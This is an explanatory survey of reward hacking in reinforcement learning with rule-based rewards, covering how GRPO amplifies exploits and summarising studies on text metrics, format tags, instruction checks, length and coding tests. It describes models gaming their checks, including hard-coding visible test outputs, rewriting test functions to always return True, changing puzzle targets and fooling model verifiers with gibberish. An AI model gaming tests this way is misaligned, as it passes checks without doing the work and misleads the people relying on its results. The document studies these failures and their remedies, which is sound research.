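# Reward hacking under rule-based rewards: how fixed criteria are gamed and whether stricter ones help

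## What is a rule-based reward, and what counts as gaming it?

A rule-based reward is a score that a fixed computer program gives to an AI model's output during training. The program might compare the last line of a maths solution with a stored answer, run code against tests, or measure how well the box a model draws around an object overlaps the box a person drew. Developers of large language models (systems that write text piece by piece) and vision-language models (which also take images as input) use these scores to make their models better at reasoning, programming and locating objects in images.

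The score stands in for a result the developers care about more, such as working software or a correctly located object. Reward hacking happens when a model in training finds ways to raise the score without improving that result, or while making it worse. The problem is older than language models, and it affects scores from people and other models as well as from fixed rules.

### How a score trains a model

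In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every output it could produce. An output sampled from the policy is a *rollout*. A *verifier*, here usually a program, checks the rollout and returns a number called the *reward*. An update then adjusts the model's parameters so that rollouts with high rewards become more probable and those with low rewards become less probable, and the cycle repeats.

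*ReSyn* (2026) describes the simplest form of the training loop. The model generates several candidate solutions to a sampled question, and a verifier returns 1 for each solution it judges correct and 0 for the rest. Training then makes the solutions that scored 1 more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave this method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The developers' purpose affects the loop only through the number the verifier returns.

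How far each update moves the policy depends on the algorithm. A popular one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The method it replaced trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and measures each rollout against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and measures each one against the others:

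$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and A_i is its *advantage*, which measures how far r_i is above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. When the reward comes only at the end, every token (word or word fragment) in the rollout gets the same advantage. A positive advantage makes all of them more probable, even those that did nothing to solve the problem. The full method also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither measure depends on whether the rollout deserved its reward.

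Suppose a model writes a group of four responses to one prompt. The prompt asks for a function that returns the largest prime factor of a whole number, and it shows three tests that the function must pass.

- Rollout A factorises the number properly and passes.
- Rollout B is three lines of code that recognise the three test inputs and return the expected outputs. It also passes.
- Rollout C uses the right method but slips in the last step, and fails one test.
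- Rollout D does not run.

The rule gives a reward of 1 for passing all three tests and 0 otherwise, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and since each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, the standard deviation is also 0.5. A and B each get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, while C and D each get (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The update therefore reinforces the lookup table as much as the real solution, and discourages the near miss as much as the program that does not run.

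If the problem is harder and A fails as well, only B scores, so the mean drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. B's advantage rises to +1.73, and the three honest attempts get −0.58 each. Training therefore reinforces the trick more strongly when fewer honest attempts succeed.

If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group teaches nothing. For this reason *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. (A rule so strict that almost everything fails produces many such empty groups, a condition known as reward sparsity.)

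The scale of training also matters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on how it trained its reasoning models, reports 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps. That is about 5.3 million scored outputs, and only a few of them need to gain reward by exploiting a weakness in the rule before the updates start to make that behavior more common.

### The usual rules

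The simplest rule is answer matching. In DeepSeek's training, the model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could find it and compare it with the known result. A separate, equally weighted format reward required the model to enclose its reasoning in designated tags. For programming problems, a compiler and prepared test cases checked the answer instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists proof checkers, database lookups for factual questions, and game results as automatic checks.

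Some tasks have a known good output but no easy way to test a new one. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on real software repairs, where running each project's code is resource-intensive and often impossible. Its rule uses a standard Python routine to compare the text of the model's patch with the human developer's, and the reward is their similarity, from 0 to 1. A badly formatted answer gets −1. *BLEUBERI* (2025) does something similar for general instructions with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences from machine translation, and its models performed about as well as models trained against a learned reward model.

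Similarity to a good answer is only indirect evidence of quality, though, since two patches can fix the same bug with almost no lines in common. In code-repair training, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that textual similarity below 0.5 tended to be an unreliable guide.

For images, the usual rule is a threshold on overlap. *Seg-Zero* (2025), a system that outlines the object a question refers to, gives a reward of 1 if the model's box overlaps the correct box by more than 0.5 on a standard scale, and 0 otherwise. Other all-or-nothing rewards require the box's coordinates to be within 10 pixels of the correct ones and the model's points to be within 100 pixels of theirs. It also rewards format, with a soft version that checks for the keywords with the right number of coordinates and a strict version that requires the exact structure.

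### Measuring boxes

*Intersection over union* (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) explains how the other measures follow from it. A predicted box is a true positive if its IoU with a target exceeds a chosen threshold, and a false positive if its IoU is below the threshold. *Precision* is the share of predictions that are right, and *recall* is the share of targets the model found.

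Say a photograph shows two dogs. The correct box for the first is 10 units wide and 10 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 2 units too far to the right. The boxes share 8 × 10 = 80 square units and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. The model draws an almost perfect box around the second dog, with an IoU of 0.9. It also draws a third box around a bush.

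With the threshold at 0.5, two of the three boxes are right and both dogs are found, so precision is 0.67 and recall is 1. With the threshold at 0.75, the first dog's box counts as a miss, and precision falls to 0.33 and recall to 0.5, although the model's output is the same.

*Mean average precision* (mAP) condenses this into a single number. A detector attaches a confidence to each box. Working from the most confident box to the least, one computes precision and recall after each box and plots precision against recall. The area under that curve is the average precision for one category, and mAP is the mean over all categories. If the second dog's box has the highest confidence, followed by the first dog's and then the bush's, average precision for dogs is 1 at the lower threshold and 0.5 at the higher. The bush doesn't reduce average precision in either case because it comes last.

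Published mAP figures use different IoU thresholds. *Object Detection for Caries or Pit and Fissure Sealing Requirement* (2023), a dental study that gives the formulas, distinguishes mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from the stricter version, which averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

### Proxy reward, true reward and hacking

The *proxy reward* is the score used in training. The *true reward* is the quality the designers wanted, which usually nobody can compute, so training uses the proxy instead. The lookup table in the example above has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of about 0. Reward hacking, or exploitation, is raising the proxy reward through behaviour that leaves the true reward unchanged or lowers it.

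In the standard example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a program learning the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) attributes this to a helper reward that was meant to guide the boat along the track but changed which behaviour scored best.

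The general principle is called Goodhart's law, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces to Goodhart in 1975. It is commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in training. Early on, outputs with a high proxy reward are mostly better outputs. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards unusual outputs for which this no longer holds. Typically, the proxy and true rewards rise together at first, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues also prove that only under demanding conditions can a proxy never fail in this way.

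Researchers define reward hacking differently. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only when the trained policy ends up with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. This gives a definite threshold, but it excludes some cases that users would count as hacking. For example, a model might learn to solve the easy half of its programming problems and return memorised outputs on the hard half. Its true reward has risen overall, so under the stricter definition this isn't hacking, though anyone relying on its code for the hard half would disagree. The broader definition therefore fits fixed rules better. Intent doesn't matter under either definition, because the update rewards the memorised outputs whatever process produced them.

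### Honest errors and unfair rejections

A policy that gets a sum wrong and receives a reward of 0 has made an ordinary error, and the rule has worked. If the verifier happens to accept a wrong answer once, that is a verifier error. It becomes reward hacking when training makes that kind of answer more common *because* the verifier accepts it.

Rules can also reject good work, and in maths they do this much more often than they accept bad work. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular answer checkers on solutions to problems from four training sets, using GPT-4o's judgement as the reference (it agreed closely with human judges on a sample). More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. They rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger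 models than from weaker ones, because the problems that only strong models can solve tend to have answers that the rules misjudge. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such rejections to ordinary words in the model's answer or in the stored answer.

Rule-based checkers can reject correct answers for trivial reasons. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known answers without changing their meaning and ran four checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. With one widely used checker in its default setting, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop could be enough to get an accepted answer rejected. Real models don't produce these variants at the same rates, so the percentages don't measure how often correct answers are rejected in an actual training run.

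Within a GRPO group, a correct answer that is wrongly rejected gets the same negative advantage as a wrong one, so training steers the policy away from good work. If a full stop caused the rejection, the policy may also learn to leave it off. That raises the proxy reward without improving the policy's maths, but it would be odd to call it gaming, because the answer already deserved the reward.

Xin also found one exploitable flaw. A checker that allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the correct value was 10,000 or more. A figure like the 99% from Huang and colleagues can easily hide a flaw like this, because it depends on which answers come up. Their answers came from models that were not being trained against those checkers at the time, and training changes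 which answers come up.

### Why developers chose rules

The main alternative is a learned reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better and then used to score the policy's outputs. It can grade an essay or a piece of advice, which no simple program can. *Tulu 3* describes RLVR as the same training objective with a verification function in place of the reward model.

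*DeepSeek-R1* gives reward hacking as a reason for replacing neural reward models with rules. DeepSeek had observed that these models are susceptible to hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. It therefore used only rules for reasoning tasks. It had no rule for general helpfulness, so it used reward models there, but it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage because it had found that longer exposure may lead to hacking.

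Huang and colleagues offer independent support from maths. Language models acting as verifiers recognised more correct answers than the rules did, but some failed during training because the policy found patterns that they wrongly accepted as correct. Empty characters or garbled text could fool verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Models with extra training as verifiers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but also easier to hack.

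*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known method with a confusingly similar name, which OpenAI used to train a model to refuse harmful requests in the right manner. The rules are plain English statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model grades each response by estimating how likely each statement is to be true, and the method adds a weighted sum of those estimates to the score of an ordinary reward model. The largest grader tested judged the statements correctly about 94% of the time, and the smallest about 44%. The rules are explicit, but a learned model applies them, so this reward has the weakness that DeepSeek was trying to avoid.

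A fixed program leaves no learned judge to fool, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* concludes that the only remaining failure is a solution that passes verification without being correct. This is a bigger problem than "only" suggests, because it includes the lookup table. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that looks only at the final answer also gives the same reward to a careful derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

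## How do language models game rules about text?

A rule about text can check only what a program can compute, such as shared words, tags, keywords, a final answer or length. Training changes the checked feature in the rewarded direction, but the rest of the text can get worse without lowering the reward.

### Similarity to a reference text

The oldest cases predate today's large language models. Researchers score machine-written summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used ROUGE-L as the reward for a model that summarised news articles. The model had already learned to predict each next word of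 the human summaries.

Reward training raised the model's ROUGE-1 score from 38.30 to 41.16. Paulus and his co-authors then asked people to rate summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without telling them which model had written which. Average readability fell from 6.76 for the starting model to 4.18 for the reward-trained one, and relevance fell from 7.14 to 6.32. The most common fault was a string of broken sentences at the end. One summary of a motor-racing report ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." and still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the starting model's more readable version scored 41.58. Words like "in" and "and" occur in almost any human summary, so stray copies of them can count as matches even when they aren't part of a sentence. When the reward was ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, summaries instead almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off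 abruptly.

The remedy was to keep the original next-word objective alongside the reward:

$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma) L_{ml}$$

Here L_rl is the loss from the ROUGE reward, L_ml is the loss for predicting human summaries word by word, and γ sets the balance. The L_ml term penalizes text that no person would write. The mixed model kept a little over half of the ROUGE-1 gain and got the best human ratings of the three models, 7.04 for readability and 7.45 for relevance. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) also used a mixed loss in all its reinforcement learning experiments to keep summaries readable. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the pure-reward model's scores out of its comparison because that model's output read so badly.

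An image-captioning metric can agree well with human judgement and still be a bad reward. SPICE turns a caption into a graph of the objects it mentions and their relations, then compares that with a graph from human captions. It agreed with human ratings much better than older word-overlap metrics did. But in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), a model trained on SPICE alone gave a photograph of a fire truck a long caption that included "with a bus on the street in front of a bus on". SPICE barely measures grammar, so repeating objects and relations did little to lower the model's score. Liu and colleagues argued that captions people like should score well, and that captions that score well should be ones people like. SPICE met only the first requirement, which can be tested on existing captions, but training depends on the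 second.

They therefore added CIDEr, a metric that compares phrasing with the human captions and so favours fluent text, and called the equal mixture SPIDEr. Raters judged captions for 492 images and found 38% acceptable when the model was trained only to predict human captions, and a significantly higher share when it was trained on SPIDEr. The SPIDEr share was also 4 percentage points higher than with training on a blend of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, although the blend-trained model scored higher on all four metrics. Raters still judged the blend-trained model better than the starting model, so optimising a similarity metric does not always make text worse, although training on SPICE alone clearly did.

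*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to name the emotions in a video, using a metric that compares its list of emotion words with a reference list. The metric disregards synonyms, so extra words aren't penalized and each one might match. The model learned to write long lists. In response, *AffectGPT-RL* multiplies the reward by a penalty that depends on the lengths of both lists.

### Format rules

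Format rewards are easy to satisfy and don't measure whether the content is good. In a small open experiment, a model with half a billion parameters was trained on 100 grade-school maths problems. The prompt asked for the final answer inside a pair of tags, and the reward checked only for the tags. Over 100 training steps, the share of responses with correct tags rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while the share with the right answer fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

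When a reward checks only for tags, a tagged wrong answer and a tagged right answer have the same advantage, so accuracy can collapse without lowering the reward. A reward for the right answer alone did the opposite, improving accuracy while the use of tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062. A weighted sum of the two, with 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, improved both. With only one run per reward, the experiment shows that this collapse can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

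Most developers combine the two, and the exploits are then subtler. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, reports that responses grew rapidly longer under a loose format rule while the reward stayed flat. The model was adding junk text at the end of its responses, which the rule allowed. A strict version of the rule stopped this.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RLVR*, give the most detailed account of how format exploits develop. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. They wanted the model to reason inside one pair of tags and then answer inside another. The reward was −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a valid format with the wrong letter, and 1 for a valid format with the right letter.

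At first the model ignored the format, then followed it wordily, and then concisely. After that it began to open its reasoning section with an answer, such as "The correct answer is C", and justify it afterwards, using far less text. Because a language model writes from left to right, reasoning that comes after the answer can't have helped to find it. Later, the model wrote step-by-step reasoning before the reasoning section and put only the conclusion inside. In the last stage it mostly returned to reasoning in the proper place, though some responses still showed the exploit.

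Zhang and colleagues tried to penalise early answers, but the model found other wordings that gave the answer away. They suspect that multiple choice is part of the cause, since a short list of options makes it easy to be right without working anything out. They also tested a reward that penalised wrong answers, and it slightly lowered performance and made early answers more common. (Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, later designed a separate penalty for each of the two exploits.)

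The model still did as well on the exam as a model trained directly on the correct answers, and it scored about 8 percentage points higher on health questions from a different test. But its reasoning became a worse account of how it reached its answers, which the rule never checked and which matters a good deal in medicine.

Sometimes the reasoning disappears. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), rewarding a model for matching the correct label shrank its explanations from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50. The explanations were often empty, followed by a bare "True" or "False". *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that had to pick the better of two research ideas, with a reward based on the answer and the format. Late in training, its responses grew much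 longer and its reward fell sharply. The responses then shrank to 9 tokens, just enough for the format and the answer, and the reward recovered to about its earlier level.

Both papers call this reward hacking, which is fair if the developers wanted usable explanations or reasoning that would carry over to harder cases. If they wanted only the label, the 9-token model was about as good as its predecessor and much cheaper to run.

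### Checkable instructions

Users often attach conditions to a request that a few lines of code can check, such as answering in under 100 words, mentioning a product three times or using no commas. The standard test, IFEval, has 25 types of these conditions. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder test, IFBench, with 58 new types. They also used such checks in training, rewarding the model for each condition it met.

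Their main model improved from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge general answers. One example shows why. The prompt asked what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and required the response to contain "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords, run to at least 972 words and highlight at least six sections. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never mentioned flowers or profit.

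Pyatkin and colleagues proposed adding a learned reward model, which scores how well the response answers the prompt. If a response meets at least some of the conditions, its reward goes up by 1 when the reward model's score is above 7 (roughly the average) and down by 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6 and the IFEval score was 86.1, but the IFBench score dropped to 30. Pyatkin and colleagues call the loss in instruction following slight, but the model kept less than a quarter of its earlier gain on the unfamiliar conditions. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) similarly checks whether the response serves the intent of the instruction, and adds "tripwires" that detect exploitation without affecting the reward.

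The fullest study is *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026). It first tests leading commercial and open models on IFBench. A program checks whether each response meets the conditions in the prompt, and three strong language models rate from 1 to 10 how well it answers the request. Every model did well on the request alone. When conditions were added, models that met more of them tended to give worse answers, and those that met the most lost the most quality. For example, the judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 9.33 for one explanation without a condition. When it was also told to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which earned full marks from the program and 2.00 from the judges.

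A comparison between companies' models can't show that the reward is the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. Yoon and colleagues therefore tested three pairs of checkpoints from the openly released OLMo 3 family, before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint met more conditions but produced lower-quality responses. That training also included other tasks, though, which may have affected the results. The best evidence comes from their own controlled runs, which used five model set-ups of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and about 95,000 prompts. The share of IFBench prompts on which a model met the conditions rose from 26.98% to 44.93% on average, while quality, rated by a single judge in these runs, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

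The difficulty of the conditions can't explain the whole drop in quality. Some loss is expected, since it is hard to write a good summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, but quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had met the conditions even before training. For example, one user asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The original model gave a sound explanation that met the condition and scored 7 for quality. The trained model replied with the single word "config", which also met the condition but scored 1.

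Their diagnosis uses Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the conditions and y the response. For any one prompt, the probability of a response given both is proportional to a product of two factors:

$$P(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; P(c \mid x, y) \times P(y \mid x)$$

The reward program measures only the first factor, which is high if the response meets the conditions. The second factor is high if the response is a plausible reply to the request on its own. "Config" is perfect on the first factor and very poor on the second.

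Yoon and colleagues tried to correct this in their smallest model by rewarding the missing factor too, but the model also gamed the new reward. They estimated the factor with a frozen copy of the original model, using the average log-probability per token that the copy assigned to the response when it saw only the request. Responses more than tripled in length and filled up with repeated phrases. Repetitive text is very predictable, so it has a high probability.

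Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), pays for likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the conditions and once without. The frozen copy then scores both answers against the request alone, which gives a lower bound ℓ₀ (from the answer with conditions) and an upper bound ℓ₁ (from the answer without). During training, a response with likelihood ℓ and condition score r_ver gets

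$$r = \begin{cases} r_{ver} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r_{ver} + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r_{ver} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \text{ or } r_{ver} = 0 \end{cases}$$

A response like "config" falls below the lower bound and misses the bonus. Repetitive text goes above the upper bound and earns nothing at all. The results for the smallest model show what each part does:

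| Reward | Conditions met (%) | Quality (1–10) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Conditions only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Conditions plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five set-ups, CALIF raised the share of prompts whose conditions were met to 34.64% and left quality at 4.59, slightly above where it started. The increase in conditions met was less than half of what the plain reward produced, but a good part of the plain reward's increase came from answers no user would want. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model worked less well than CALIF. On the smallest model, it restored quality only at a setting where the share of prompts whose conditions were met barely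 rose, from 22.22% to 23.00%.

On three further benchmarks that grade responses against written criteria, CALIF beat the original models on 40 of 45 measures, while the plain reward beat them on 14. Rewards from a language model judge generally led to higher quality ratings than CALIF, as expected when training and grading use the same prompt, but did worse on most other measures. CALIF assumes that the original model already answers the request well, and if it doesn't, the range preserves a mediocre answer.

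### Answer matching in mathematics

Answer matching is much harder to satisfy with empty text. Huang and colleagues, whose figures on wrongly rejected answers appear above, also compared rules and models as verifiers while training a 7-billion-parameter model. In one run, a rule-based checker alone decided the reward. In others, a small language model rechecked every answer the rule had rejected, which recovers correct answers in unusual notation. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o independently judged responses to 1,000 training questions, so that a gap between its judgments and the training reward would reveal exploitation.

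With the rule alone, the training reward and GPT-4o's assessment stayed close together throughout. With a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier given extra training for the job, the training reward surged after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o's assessment fell steeply, and accuracy eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single character such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. This wouldn't work against the rule, because gibberish can't equal a stored number.

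The rule's drawback was that it rejected some correct answers. The policy trained with it averaged 55.0 on six maths benchmarks. Adding a second check by the same small model, without the extra training, raised this to 57.3, with no sign of exploitation. The policy trained with the exploited verifier reached 55.6 at its best checkpoint. On general science questions, the rule recognised only 47% of correct answers, and the gap between it and the combined checker grew to 3.6 points.

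The comparison doesn't show that every model-based verifier will be exploited. The exploited one wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but another that returns a verdict directly stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement for a whole run. Still, a run without exploitation is weak evidence that a verifier is safe. The small model without extra training wasn't exploited when it served as the verifier, yet it accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols that Huang and colleagues deliberately fed it. They suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness.

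### Length rules

Length is easy to measure, and developers have tried both to lengthen responses and to shorten them. In the bachelor's thesis *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta tested a bonus for longer responses on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and grade-school maths. With rewards for accuracy and format only, the model reached 48.4% accuracy and averaged 287 tokens per response. With a length bonus and a repetition check added, it reached 22.8% and averaged 412 tokens. Three of the five runs collapsed into wordy text with no content.

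The bonus could do so much harm, despite a weight of only 0.1 against 0.8 for accuracy, because GRPO scales rewards by their spread within a group. Even a tiny bonus therefore has its full effect when accuracy doesn't distinguish the rollouts. The bonus was meant to encourage longer attempts at problems the model got wrong, so a wrong answer of 250 tokens lost 0.05 and one of 500 tokens lost only 0.01. In a group of four wrong answers, two of each length and otherwise equal, the accuracy term cancels out. The mean length term is −0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the long answers get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1, the same advantages that right and wrong answers get in an evenly split group. The repetition check looked for repeated three-word sequences, so varied padding could pass it.

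Pradipta also tried a reward for markers such as "Step 1" and "First". Nearly all responses then contained them, but accuracy was 29.9%. Even under the simplest reward, 64.9% of responses contained them. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may do better.

More often the worry is that responses are too long. *Ring-Zero* tracked questions that its model already answered correctly at the first attempt, and found that responses to them kept growing during training. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but increased reward only marginally. The usual remedy is a length penalty. In the standard form that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses, a correct response earns 1 minus a small amount per token, and a wrong one earns 0. The paper reports that this often lowers performance, partly because the penalty does not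 adjust to the difficulty of the problem. Hard problems may need long solutions, and a fixed deduction per token reduces the reward for those the most.

A refined version compares a response only with other correct responses to the same question. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for a correct response:

$$R = 1 - \alpha \cdot \sigma\left(\frac{\text{length} - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

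Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A correct response of average length for its question loses α/2 in reward, however long that average is, so the penalty is no longer larger for hard questions.

A length penalty can also hurt performance when a model's long responses aren't reward hacking. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's score on CL-bench, the paper's main benchmark, from 22.8 to 24.6, and made its responses much longer. The researchers suspected reward hacking, so they added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens and wiped out the reward at 16,000. Reasoning shrank to about 4,000 tokens on average, and the score fell to 20.91, lower than before reinforcement learning, so at least some of the extra length was evidently useful.

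## How do coding models game tests?

A test suite runs the program a model wrote and compares the results with the correct ones. Padding and stray keywords earn nothing, so tests are much harder to satisfy with empty text than format or length rules are. But a suite covers only a few of the inputs a program might receive. It also runs on the same computer as the model's code, and sometimes the model can reach the files that decide its score.

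Tests check so few inputs that they let through honest mistakes as well as tricks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) gives the example of a function that should calculate how long a character stays poisoned after a series of attacks. The model's version miscounts when attacks overlap, but it passes because none of the three visible tests contains an overlap. The paper classes this as an ordinary bug, since nothing in the code refers to the tests. A reward based on those three tests would still reinforce the faulty function as strongly as a correct one.

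### Three ways to pass without a solution

The simplest exploit is to special-case the visible tests. The program recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, like the lookup table for prime factors described earlier. A model can do this whenever its prompt shows the tests. A larger set of hidden tests catches most such programs.

Changing the tests is more drastic. A model that can edit the test file, or supply the function that runs the tests, can put in a check that always succeeds. Adding more tests to the file doesn't help then, because the model can replace them all.

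A model can also make a failed run look like a pass without changing the tests. The training program often reads only a signal or report from the test software, which the model's code may be able to influence. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes coding environments deliberately left open to such tricks. The model's program can exit with a success signal before any test runs, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or change the recorded result to "passed".

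*SimHack* (2026) builds the first two exploits into separate training environments, using the same pool of medium and hard programming problems. The reward in both is

$$r = 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{compiles}] + 3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{passes the full tests or the weak check}]$$

where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In one environment, the weak check runs a test function that the model may write itself. In the other, it runs only the examples in the problem statement. A program that compiles but fails everything earns 0.5. A real solution earns 3.5, and so does a program that has memorised the examples. The prompt in the second environment asks for the most minimal code that should pass the examples, which comes close to requesting the exploit, so hacking there is weak evidence about ordinary requests.

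### A sum inside a software task

To measure how often a model cheats, researchers need to know which of the passing programs really work, and checking this for realistic software takes a lot of work. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this problem by putting a simple arithmetic puzzle inside a programming task. The model must reach a target number by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a few given numbers, using each exactly once. It gets two Python files, one with the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the answer, and the other with the function that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both.

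The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test file reports success, and 0 otherwise. The true reward, which is never used in training, comes from checking the model's answer against the *original* numbers and target. A response counts as hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

In one puzzle, the goal is to combine the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57. An honest answer is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10, but two trained models passed the test without finding it. The first replaced the checking function with one that always returns True and submitted an empty answer. The second worked out that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 is 175 and changed the target to 175.

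Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on worked examples from a stronger model. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Following common practice, they kept every example that passed its tests, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these were hacks. The filter couldn't remove them because it used the same proxy reward they had satisfied, passing the tests.

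They then trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles, using a reward that combined the proxy reward with a basic format reward. Without the fine-tuning stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. Adding that stage changed the results for those six considerably. All of them still began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both from Alibaba, reached peaks of 80–90%. Their true reward dropped as cheating increased, so they were losing a skill they already had. In a final test where the model always chose the most probable next token, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96.3% of the time.

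Other models were more resistant. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

To test whether the cheating examples caused this effect, rather than something else about fine-tuning, Khalifa and colleagues removed them all and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, so the cheating examples were the cause, at least for this model. The true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried on it.

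GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage, which helps explain how so few examples can have such a large effect. These runs used eight rollouts per puzzle, so a single hack among seven honest failures gets an advantage of +2.65 (leaving out the format reward). A lone honest solution to a hard puzzle would get the same advantage, but it solves only that puzzle, whereas a test file that always returns True works on every puzzle in the training set.

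A further experiment kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheating examples. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time at all three shares, and higher shares only made it reach that rate sooner. The 5% set contained 100 cheating examples, fewer than in the first experiment, where the model cheated less than 20% of the time. The share of cheating examples therefore seems to matter more than their number, although the two experiments also differed in the total amount of data.

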